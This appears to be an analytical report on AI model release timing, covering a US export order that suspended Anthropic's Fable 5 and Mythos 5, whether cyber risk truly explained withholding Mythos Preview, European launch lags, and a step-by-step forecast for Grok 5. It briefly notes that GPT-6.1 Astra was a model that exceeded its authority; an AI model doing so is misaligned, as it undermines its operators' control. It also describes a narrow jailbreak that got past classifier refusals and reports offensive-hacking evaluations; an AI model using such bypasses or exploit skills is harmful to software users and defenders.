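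Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI, the department's testing office, was responsible for such assessments.

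### How a rule about nationality became a shutdown for everyone

Export law normally concerns goods that cross a border, but US rules also count it as an export when a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil. This is called a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that US citizens and lawful residents don't count as foreign, wherever they were born.

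A rule based on location would have been fairly easy to apply. Anthropic could have blocked internet and billing addresses outside the United States, and most American customers would have kept access to the model, though some people would have got around the block. But neither address shows a customer's citizenship. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

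The API made the problem worse because a firm that builds Claude into its own software sends requests on behalf of its staff and customers, so Anthropic may not know who is using the model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned firms that the rule could apply to internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to the models, as well as to people who log in directly.

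Even a small share of foreign staff affects most firms. Suppose that 4% of employees at American companies are foreign nationals without permanent residence. The chance that a firm of 50 people has at least one of them, if hiring is random, is

1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87

So Anthropic would have had to block or question about 87% of firms of that size to keep out 4% of their staff. Mistakes carried criminal penalties and Anthropic had no time to collect documents, so shutting everyone out was the only option that clearly complied.

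The Commerce Department's authority to do this is doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown pointed out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Someone who uses Claude over the internet sees its answers but not its weights. The department could reply that a rival can train a copy on enough of those answers. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing, because people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version. The military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited covers only certain countries, but his order also applied to Canadians and Germans.

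The legal affairs site Lawfare was more sympathetic, calling the legal framework at least plausible on its face. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

For someone forecasting a release, the speed of the procedure matters more than the legal merits. The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company with immediate effect. Kessler said such letters don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do. Forecasters are therefore unlikely to anticipate one.

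### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was too narrow to justify a recall. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of attacks and be much more serious. Anthropic thought perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, so if governments recalled a model over every narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything.

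The company later gave stronger evidence by testing the reported tasks on other models. Several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the one exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, other models already offered attackers almost everything that blocking Fable 5 denied them.

The jailbreak worked partly because Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, so that dangerous requests would be harder to get through. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique bypassed some of these extra refusals but did not get dangerous requests through.

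Anthropic ran these tests on its own product. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, though many security teams also wanted the model back for their own work. The government's case is hard to judge because its original letter gave no details of the security concern. A person close to Anthropic also said that officials had tested and approved Fable 5 before its launch, which would be awkward for the government.

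Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during routine programming. Customers regained access to the model, but it was somewhat worse to use and, by Anthropic's own account of the risk, very little safer.

### Who got access back, and when

The government relented in stages. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that a second letter, on 26 June, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions. The letter also exempted the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic from the licence rule, according to ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Anthropic therefore only had to check whether an organisation was on a list, instead of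 checking passports. But a lawyer at a free speech group complained that nobody knew how officials had picked the organisations.

Fable 5 stayed unavailable until the department withdrew all the controls on 30 June. The table shows the number of days from 12 June until each group could use its model again.

| Group | Model | Access restored | Days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers in the US | Fable 5 | 1 July | 19 |
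| Ordinary customers abroad | Fable 5 | 1 July | 19 |
| Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff | Mythos 5 | from 26 June | 14 |
| Other Mythos 5 partners | Mythos 5 | 30 June at the earliest | 18 or more |
| Some early users of Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | never lost it | 0 |

Baran counts 18 days because the legal controls ended on 30 June, a day before Fable 5 came back.

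The order was about foreigners, but its effect depended less on nationality than on whether a customer belonged to an organisation that officials had vetted. Americans lost Fable 5 for just as long as foreigners did. A Canadian engineer at an approved bank in New York could have regained access to Mythos 5 five days before an American outside any approved organisation regained access to Fable 5.

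As conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these two models and future ones, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks its commitments or circumstances change. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to build its own AI.

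Foreign institutions that wanted Mythos itself waited longer than ordinary customers abroad. Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, reports that the European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5. That was 93 days after the first partners got it. The export order explains part of the wait, but the two sides also spent months negotiating what kind of access ENISA would have. Constantin wrote that the order had cut ENISA off, which is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account that the access was still only a proposal.

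ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute did not get it either, the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute resumed testing with the 5.2 models in November. Its absence in September is weak evidence of when British customers get a model, because testing bodies and paying customers get access separately.

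### Ordinary delays in Europe

Most delays in releases abroad have nothing to do with national security. Based on GovAI's count, a forecaster with no other information about a product can assume an initial chance of about 89% that it reaches the EU on time and 93% that it reaches the UK on time.

The cases below are some of the better-known exceptions, and all of them reached Europe in 2025. The dates come from the companies' own announcements. The list should not be used to estimate the typical lag, because people remember the long ones.

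| Product | US launch | Late in | Launch there | Lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 Oct 2024 | EU | 31 Mar 2025 | 154 |
| Sora (OpenAI's video generator) | 9 Dec 2024 | EU and UK | 28 Feb 2025 | 81 |
| Operator (OpenAI's web-browsing agent) | 23 Jan 2025 | UK | 21 Feb 2025 | 29 |
| Deep research in ChatGPT | 2 Feb 2025 | EU and UK | 5 Feb 2025 | 3 |
| AI Mode in Google Search | 20 May 2025 | UK | 28 Jul 2025 | 69 |
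| AI Mode in Google Search | 20 May 2025 | Germany | 8 Oct 2025 | 141 |

Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that makes the largest platforms open up to competitors. It said the law's interoperability rules might force it to weaken users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, replied in June 2024 that Apple had in effect admitted the features would shut out competitors. Apple launched them anyway nine months later. Google brought AI Mode to Britain ten weeks before Germany and didn't name a law as the reason. The Digital Markets Act is an obvious possible reason, since it restricts how Google can favour its own services in search results.

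Data protection concerns delayed the European launch of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta paused the training and also postponed the chatbot's European launch, saying that without local data it would be second-rate. A text-only version reached the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after the chatbot's American debut.

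The AI Act appears less often among the stated reasons. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, after almost all the launches in the table. Five days later, OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on the same day, so the duties evidently didn't delay that launch. The act could matter more now that the Commission can enforce these duties.

A chip shortage is also a poor explanation for a release that lags in one region. A chip in Texas can serve a customer in Lyon almost as well as a customer in Dallas, so a company short of chips has little reason to stagger access by country. When OpenAI ran out of chips for GPT-4.5, it staggered access by subscription plan.

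Most of the late arrivals in the table are product features rather than models. Sora is the exception, though OpenAI launched it with a consumer app. Features are probably delayed more often because one that remembers past conversations, reads the user's screen or sits inside a dominant search engine raises privacy and competition questions that the model alone does not. A model sold through an API responds to whatever the customer sends it, and the customer takes on much of the responsibility for personal data. Fable 5, by contrast with the late features, returned to customers worldwide on a single day, even after an order aimed at foreigners.

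Meta is an exception, and its releases are a poor guide to how other companies will treat Europe. Its licence for the Llama 4 models, which it released in April 2025, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, though Europeans could use products that others had built with the models. When Meta first adopted this policy in 2024, it cited an unpredictable regulatory environment and complained mainly about data protection law. Meta also opened its Muse Spark API only to American developers.

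### What a forecast has to specify

"Will the model be out in Europe by 1 August?" is too vague to answer for the model that Anthropic released in June 2026, because access depended on the customer and the product. On that date, a subscriber in Lyon could use Fable 5, which had been back for a month, but ENISA was still negotiating for access to Mythos 5. A French company on the Enterprise plan could not yet use Mythos to scan its code, but it could three weeks later.

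A usable forecast question specifies the users, the country and the channel: "Will a new customer in France be able to use this model in the developer's own app, on a plan costing no more than $20 a month, by 1 August?" A question for a security team also has to specify the task, because the model may be on sale in France while its classifiers still send that team's requests to an older model.

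## Checking whether the stated reason is the real one

Companies gain more from some explanations for a delay than from others. Calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound powerful and its owner sound responsible, whereas a chip shortage worries customers and a disappointing model worries investors. A developer with two true reasons will probably give the more flattering one, making its statement honest but incomplete.

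Each cause may also be enough to stop a launch by itself. If a developer lacks both reliable misuse classifiers and spare chips, fixing only one of these problems won't get the model out. Checking a stated reason means asking whether the model would have come out sooner without that problem. Outsiders can't test this directly, but five checks give partial answers.

| Check | Counts for the stated reason | Counts against it |
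|---|---|---|
| Does the company restrict its own use as well as the public's? | staff lose access or work under new limits | staff use the model freely |
| Does the delay cost it revenue? | it gives up sales that it had the chips to serve | it couldn't have served more customers anyway |
| Do outside testers confirm the problem? | independent tests find the same danger or fault | they find nothing unusual |
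| Does release follow once the company fixes the stated problem? | the launch comes soon after the fix | the model stays back, or launches without the fix |
| Does a rival ship something comparable without the same hold? | rivals hold back similar models too | a rival sells one openly and little harm follows |

Evidence helps to identify the real reason for a delay only if the competing explanations predict different evidence. Staff would keep using an unreleased model whether their company feared hackers or had too few chips to serve customers, so their use of it does little to show which explanation is right.

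### The hold on Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a good model to try the checks on because Anthropic gave a reason, published test results and set a price. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review. It was the first such review Anthropic had arranged before wide internal use. The public first heard of the model in March through a data leak, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026).

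On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described a programme for selected organisations to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

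| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since staff access |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff start using Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing | 42 |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more organisations | 98 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general sale, and partners can upgrade to Mythos 5 | 105 |
| 6 October | Anthropic starts moving Glasswing members into a wider programme with three levels of access | 224 |
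| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 258 |

Amodei dated the hold from February to June, which is about three and a half months. Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale. Anthropic (2026) describes the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a new one, so by June the company had changed more than the safeguards.

### Four explanations

Anthropic's explanation is that Mythos Preview was too good at breaking into software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared it with Opus 4.6, then the company's best public model, on flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 had turned the flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program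 overnight and had a complete attack by morning.

In the version of the Firefox test that Anthropic describes in the system card, almost every successful attack used the same two flaws, and the test left out the sandbox that normally contains a compromised browser. The 181 successes were therefore not 181 different ways into a real user's computer. But more than 99% of the flaws the model had found elsewhere had not yet been fully patched, so attackers with the same model could have found many of them too. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to gain more from such models in the long run, but thought attackers might gain more at first.

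Anthropic's wording allows for other motives. It wrote in the system card that it withheld the model "largely" because of its cyber abilities. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's skill at writing attacks "one of our primary motivations". Anthropic also wrote in a system card footnote that its safety policy did not require the hold, so outsiders have no published threshold to check the decision against.

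A second explanation is that the model was too costly to serve. The security expert Bruce Schneier said that Anthropic was already straining to meet demand for its coding agent and could not have served Mythos to everyone, according to Waters's Financial Times column, *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity*. An Economist article, *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026), drew a similar conclusion from Mythos's price, five times that of Opus 4.6.

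Keeping the model private also protected it from distillation, which requires sending a model a large number of questions and training another model to produce similar answers. This costs much less than developing the original model. In February Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs of distilling its models on an industrial scale. iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg story, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were sharing what they knew about stopping distillation.

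Publicity is another possible motive. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* quotes Altman comparing Anthropic to a company that announces it is about to drop a bomb on people and offers to sell them a shelter for $100 million, which he called "incredible marketing". Altman runs Anthropic's closest competitor, but Anthropic did get attention. The Economist reported that the board of an Asian bank had called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could join Glasswing. Amodei later used Mythos Preview in *Policy on the AI Exponential* as his main example of why governments should regulate AI more strictly, so the episode also helped Anthropic politically.

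Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* accepts that the cautious release may have been justified and that Anthropic believes its own safety arguments, but points out that the resulting policies keep turning out to be good for business. If that is right, evidence that Anthropic's leaders were sincere would not show that safety alone determined the release date.

### Own use and lost revenue

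Anthropic restricted its own use of Mythos Preview for only a day. Staff then used it extensively, and in a survey they estimated a roughly fourfold productivity gain over using no AI. This is weak evidence against the stated reason, because the danger Anthropic described came from hostile users, and it could reasonably trust its own engineers with a tool that it wouldn't sell to strangers. Internal use is a much stronger check when the fault lies in the model's behaviour, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that exceeds its authority can do so with staff too. Limits on internal use can also make a false reason look true, since a company might impose them just to save chips.

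The free internal use would also fit a company that wanted to keep its best model for building its own products. Anthropic did share the model with Google and Microsoft, which sell competing products, but its terms limited partners to cybersecurity work, so they couldn't legitimately use it to build rivals to Claude.

The revenue check is hard to apply when chips are scarce. Suppose a chip generates a million tokens an hour with Opus 4.6 but only 200,000 with Mythos Preview, because Mythos needs five times as much computing power per token. At the models' actual prices of $25 and $125 per million tokens, the chip earns $25 an hour with either one. Withholding Mythos would then cost Anthropic nothing in immediate sales, as long as customers want more Opus than it can supply.

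The $100 million in credits was the retail value, so Anthropic gave up less than that. If running the model cost a fifth of its price, the credits would have cost Anthropic at most $20 million. But the hold did risk driving customers away. Axios reported that some developers thought in April that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and that OpenAI was courting them. Releasing Mythos publicly might have won them back. This gives the stated reason some support, but not much, because a company also loses sales when its model doesn't work.

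### What outside testers confirmed

The best independent evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also had the model attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

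The institute's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts in May.

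The public had to rely mostly on Anthropic's word about flaws in real software, because Anthropic couldn't describe unpatched flaws without helping attackers. Instead, it published a hash of some of its findings. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if even one character of the document changes. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed in April. Anthropic promised to publish the document for each flaw within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker, so the deadline for a flaw reported on 7 April was 20 August.

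All of this can confirm that a danger exists without showing that it caused the delay. The institute tested what the model could do, but not whether Anthropic's classifiers could have made it safe enough to sell in April. Schneier thought that someone could equally well have raised the same alarm six months earlier or later. AI Futures Notes tentatively argued that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because a model at that level didn't pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. Even if the hold was unnecessary, Anthropic could still have been sincere about its reason for it.

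### Did release follow the fix?

In April Anthropic said that a wider release of models like Mythos depended on safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them first on a less capable Opus model. On 9 June it declared the safeguards "robust enough" and released Fable 5. Outside testers looking for a bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK institute had made some progress towards one. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing the model then because it had more confidence in its safeguards. These events are so far consistent with the stated reason.

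But a week earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the necessary safeguards. Anthropic could hardly have built them in seven days, so it probably settled for cruder ones. The June post called for strong, precise safeguards, whereas those on Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry questions, along with risky cybersecurity requests, to an older model. Penn told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026) that the safeguards were deliberately conservative at first.

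If crude safeguards were acceptable in June, they might have been acceptable earlier. Anthropic already had classifiers monitoring the Glasswing partners' requests in April, but chose not to block any so that trusted defenders could work freely. Outsiders don't know how well those classifiers would have stood up to determined attackers.

Other things had also changed by June. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview, although Anthropic described the new model as equally good or somewhat better in most cases. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public just over a week before the launch, which gave it a new reason to show growth. The main way this check misleads is that a launch that follows the stated fix may also follow several other changes.

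Anthropic was still short of capacity at the launch. It made Fable 5 fully available through the API but planned to include it in subscriptions only until 22 June, and to restore it to them when it had enough capacity. So once safety was no longer a reason to delay, Anthropic responded to a chip shortage by rationing the model, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4.5. It might have chosen differently for a model that sold for two and a half times as much and was perhaps that much more expensive to run.

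Anthropic has since kept putting models with strong cyber abilities on general sale. In its internal cybersecurity tests, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5. This supports its claim that such abilities don't rule out a public release if the safeguards are good enough.

### What a rival did

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In February the UK institute had estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both models substantially exceeded that trend. OpenAI relied on stricter safeguards for the public than for vetted users, and Anthropic might have been able to do something similar in April.

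However, the newer version of Mythos outperformed GPT-5.5 in the institute's May tests, so the two models weren't equal. A rival's launch may also show only that the rival accepts more risk. A rival's caution doesn't prove that the danger was real, either. On 14 April OpenAI announced a version of GPT-5.4 with stronger hacking abilities for vetted users only, but OpenAI, too, was short of chips and had complained about distillation, so it had the same commercial reasons for holding a model back.

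### Which explanations survive

Cyber risk was very probably a real reason for the hold. A government institute independently found the ability Anthropic was worried about. Anthropic also named its condition for release in advance, and when it released a model of this class, it added safeguards against that ability.

Publicity is a much weaker explanation. Anthropic surely knew that the hold would attract attention, but a public launch would have attracted plenty too, and Anthropic began selling a comparable model to everyone nine weeks later. There is no sign that a wish for publicity lengthened the delay.

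Distillation is harder to rule out, because Fable 5 launched with both a classifier against it and safeguards against hacking. Anthropic also treats distillation as partly a safety problem, since a copied model could reach the public without safeguards. But it didn't mention distillation when it announced Project Glasswing, and it had kept selling its earlier models after catching people copying them. Preventing distillation was probably an extra benefit of the hold rather than the main reason for it.

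The evidence can't fully separate cyber risk from the cost of serving the model. Both explain why Anthropic gave early access to a small group, and why it widened access once it had better safeguards and a cheaper model. But cost alone doesn't explain well why there was no general release. When OpenAI was out of chips, it still sold GPT-4.5 to anyone who would pay, at a higher price than Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview. Anthropic could also have used a high price to limit demand. Cyber risk therefore better explains why ordinary customers couldn't buy Mythos Preview at any price, though cost may have made Anthropic less eager to end the hold.

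The most useful figure would be how many chip-hours Mythos Preview and Fable 5 each need to generate a million tokens. If that number fell by about 60% from the first model to the second, as the price did, a shortage of capacity could explain much of the timing. If it barely changed, the high price in April must have had another cause, and the cost explanation would lose its main support.

Dated results from Anthropic's classifier tests, along with the standard the company had set for release, would be better still. The stated reason determined the date if the classifiers failed that standard until early June. If they had already passed in April, something else determined it, and the place to look would be the internal paper behind the 7 April decision.

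## Forecasting a release date step by step

Forecasting a release date takes five steps: write a question that somebody can settle, start from how similar announcements turned out, adjust for known causes of delay, update on new evidence, and score the forecast. The example here is whether Grok 5 will be generally available by 10 February 2027, the end of the "2 or 3 months" in which Musk, on 10 November 2026, expected it to surpass Claude Opus 5.5.

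### Writing the question

The forecasting question has to specify the model's name, which users must have access, in which country and through which channel, the deadline, and what happens if the company renames the model. Two betting exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, use different rules for the release of Grok 5. Kalshi's rule, reproduced in ClearMarket's *Will xAI release Grok 5 by December 31, 2025?* (2026), excludes a closed beta but accepts a release limited to an expensive subscription. Polymarket's rule, reproduced in ClearMarket's *Grok 5 released by December 31?*, also accepts an open waiting list. If xAI opened a list on 9 February and let nobody in until March, Polymarket would probably pay out even though no customer could use the model yet.

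Polymarket also accepts a differently named model if people recognise it as the successor to Grok 4. The same clause mattered for Claude 5, because Anthropic never released a model with exactly that name. Polymarket Explorer's *Will Claude 5 be released by June 12, 2026?* lists Claude 5 contracts at 100% just after Claude Fable 5 launched.

The question about Claude Mythos was harder to resolve. Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos released by…?* required a public model that either had Mythos in its name or was confirmed to be the one in the March leak. Fable 5 didn't have the name, and Anthropic described the model behind it as new, so a strict reader could have answered no. Yet contracts on a public Mythos model also went to 100% in June. A later question, Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026), treated the two names as one model. It also specified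 US customers, which was sensible while an export order was in force.

Another option is to ask about a class of models. Polymarket Explorer's *Next Mythos-class model released by September 30, 2026?* (2026) counts any public model that Anthropic describes as "Mythos-class". The question still works if the model's name changes, but the answer depends partly on how Anthropic chooses to describe its models.

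Even the developer's name can change. Axios called Grok's maker SpaceXAI in July 2026, and by 30 November the company was calling itself SpaceXSI, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). A forecaster also needs to be careful about the release channel. Musk promised that users of Grok Bot, an AI agent for paying subscribers, would get Grok 4.8 first, and Tesla Mag's *Grok 4.8 arrive cette semaine, annonce Elon Musk* (2026) noted that he hadn't mentioned the ordinary Grok app.

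A question that avoids these problems could read:

> Will xAI, or any company that takes over its models, let any new adult customer in the United States use Grok 5 by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on 10 February 2027? Access through the Grok app, website or API counts, at any price. Invitation-only tests, waiting lists and rollouts to selected Bot users do not count. A renamed model counts only if the company confirms that it was previously called Grok 5. The answer will be based on the company's announcement or, if that is unclear, on two independent news reports of working access. If access is suspended after the release, the answer is still yes.

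The last sentence is there because of Fable 5, which Anthropic switched off three days after launch.

### From a base rate to a probability

The next step is to find the closest kind of announcement. OpenAI's written promises in 2026, each made with a preview, would justify a high starting probability. Musk's firm deadlines justify a low one, since he has met one of five. That gives Grok 5 a starting probability of 20%. Probabilities are easier to adjust as odds:

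odds = p / (1 − p) = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio. This is the chance of seeing the evidence if Grok 5 ships in time, divided by the chance of seeing it if Grok 5 doesn't. The percentages below are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

| Evidence | Chance if Grok 5 ships in time | Chance if it doesn't | Ratio |
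|---|---|---|---|
| Musk said when Grok 5 should beat Opus 5.5, but not when it would launch | 35% | 50% | 0.7 |
| Grok 4.8 was still unreleased on 6 December | 30% | 75% | 0.4 |
| Musk said Grok Bot cost too much to serve | 45% | 50% | 0.9 |

The first ratio is below one because Musk usually gives a launch date when he has one in mind. A model can also beat a rival in the company's own tests weeks before customers get it.

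The second ratio matters most. In mid-November Musk spoke of a limited rollout of Grok 4.8 followed by one or two weeks of refinement, and that window has passed, according to Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026). Grok 5 probably depends on the same new software, and xAI is unlikely to launch it before Grok 4.8. But xAI can release models in quick succession and should not have to rewrite the software again, so the ratio is not lower.

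The third piece of evidence is weak. Musk wrote on 1 November that the cost of serving Grok Bot was "unsustainably high relative to revenue", as quoted in Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026), and xAI cut users' weekly limits. Grok 5 should cost more to run than Grok 4.8, since Musk has described versions with at least twice as many parameters. But a release at any price would count for the forecast, so xAI could release Grok 5 and limit demand by charging a lot.

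Multiplying everything gives

0.25 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.063

and converting the odds back gives 0.063 / 1.063, or about 6%.

Doubling the Grok 4.8 ratio from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the odds to 0.126 and the probability to 11%. Doubling either of the other two ratios would have the same effect, so the size of an error matters more than which ratio it is in.

A pessimist might use ratios of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, which give 2%. An optimist might use 0.9, 0.6 and 1. Because the base rate comes from only five deadlines, the optimist could also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a standard correction for small samples. That raises the starting probability to 2/7, or 29%, which the optimist's ratios lower to 18%. The forecast is therefore 6%, with a range of 2% to 18%.

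Multiplying ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and here they aren't quite. The delay to Grok 4.8 is partly another example of Musk's optimism about dates, which the base rate already includes. Using a ratio of 0.2 for the delay would count some of that optimism twice.

As a check, we can use a cruder method that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed in 1993. If we know only that a process has lasted t days, the chance that it ends in the next d days is d / (t + d). On 6 December people had been waiting for Grok 5 for 486 days, and 66 days remained until the deadline, so the chance is 66/552, or 12%. This is within the range but higher than 6%, because Gott's rule doesn't account for the unfinished model ahead of Grok 5 in the queue.

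### Updating on new signs

Grok 4.5 provides a rough timetable. Musk announced the end of its pretraining on 25 May, and Axios reported the launch 44 days later, on 8 July. (The July date narrows the range in the earlier count and makes the model 33 days late.) At the same pace, Grok 5 would have to finish pretraining by 28 December to launch by 10 February. If xAI gave the government the full 30 days to review it, officials would need the model by 11 January, even with no partner preview.

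Suppose there is an 80% chance that Musk would announce the end of pretraining by 28 December if Grok 5 were on course, and a 20% chance if it were not. An announcement would then multiply the odds by four and raise the forecast from 6% to 20%. Silence would multiply the odds by a quarter (0.2/0.8) and lower the forecast to about 2%. Setting both ratios beforehand makes it harder to treat silence as neutral once the date passes.

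The table ranks signs from the most specific to the least.

| Sign | What it identifies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System card | a finished model, with test results | usually appears on launch day |
| Cloud partner's listing with a price | the model and a place to buy it | access may still be restricted |
| Model name in an API or developer tool | the model | may be a test or a placeholder |
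| Private or anonymous outside test | a working version | its final name and date can change |
| Teaser image | perhaps a date | people read dates into pictures |
| An executive's "soon" | an intention | may not refer to general release |

Even a system card doesn't guarantee general availability, since Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview and never put that model on general sale. A cloud listing can predict a release or count as one, depending on how the forecasting question defines a release. Manifold's *Claude Fable released by June 17?* (2026), a question on a play-money betting site, counted availability in a major cloud catalogue as a release.

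Model names found in software have recently helped predict launches. According to Manifold, observers found "claude-fable-5" in model trackers in early June, and Anthropic launched the model on 9 June. A leak from OpenAI's Codex tool came shortly before the launch of GPT-5.5. Such names appear days rather than months before a launch, so their absence in early December is little evidence against a launch in February.

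Anonymous tests can come before a company announces a release date. Grok 4.20 had already competed unannounced in a stock-trading contest when Musk said in December 2025 that it would come out in "3 or 4 weeks" (Çelebi, 2025, *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.20 release in 3-4 weeks*).

Even the weakest signs attract attention. In early December 2026, a teaser for Grok 4.8 with a pale "9" in one corner started a rumour of a launch on 9 December. Schock stressed that this was one reader's interpretation and that the company had confirmed nothing. The rumour justifies a likelihood ratio only slightly above one for Grok 4.8 and almost no change to the forecast for Grok 5.

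### When the developer has given no date

Anthropic and OpenAI seldom announce a date far in advance, so there is often no promise to start from. A forecaster can instead add the developer's average interval between major releases to the date of its latest one. For OpenAI's main models in 2026, the intervals are:

| Model | Generally available | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | – |
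| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 September | 57 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 74 |

The four intervals average about 64 days (257/4), which suggests the next release will come around 20 January 2027. The shortest and longest intervals give a range from 5 January to 2 February. Four intervals are too few to estimate how often a release would fall outside that range.

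The result depends heavily on which models count as major. Segreto found an average gap of only 35 days for OpenAI in the first half of 2026, because his list of flagships is longer. Old intervals are also misleading because the gaps have shrunk. By his count, OpenAI's average gap was 103 days in 2024 and 52 in 2025, while Anthropic's fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026. But he doubts the gaps can keep halving, since part of the change came from releasing smaller updates instead of saving everything for an annual launch.

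This simple method did fairly well in a small test on OpenAI's own releases. Adding the average of the three earlier release intervals, 61 days, to GPT-6 Astra's release date gives a forecast of 4 November for the next model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 13 days after that date, having paused training and scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic's next release is harder to predict. The company released five models in its Opus and Fable lines from 9 June to 9 November: Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The four intervals between them average 38 days (153/4), which points to 17 December. This method assumes that Anthropic is working as it did before, but its pause on some releases may still be in force, so 17 December may be too early.

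A return to service can also look like a release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* has notices of the suspension and the redeployment above the original launch announcement. Counting Fable 5's return on 1 July as a sixth release would cut the average to 31 days, although customers got no new model.

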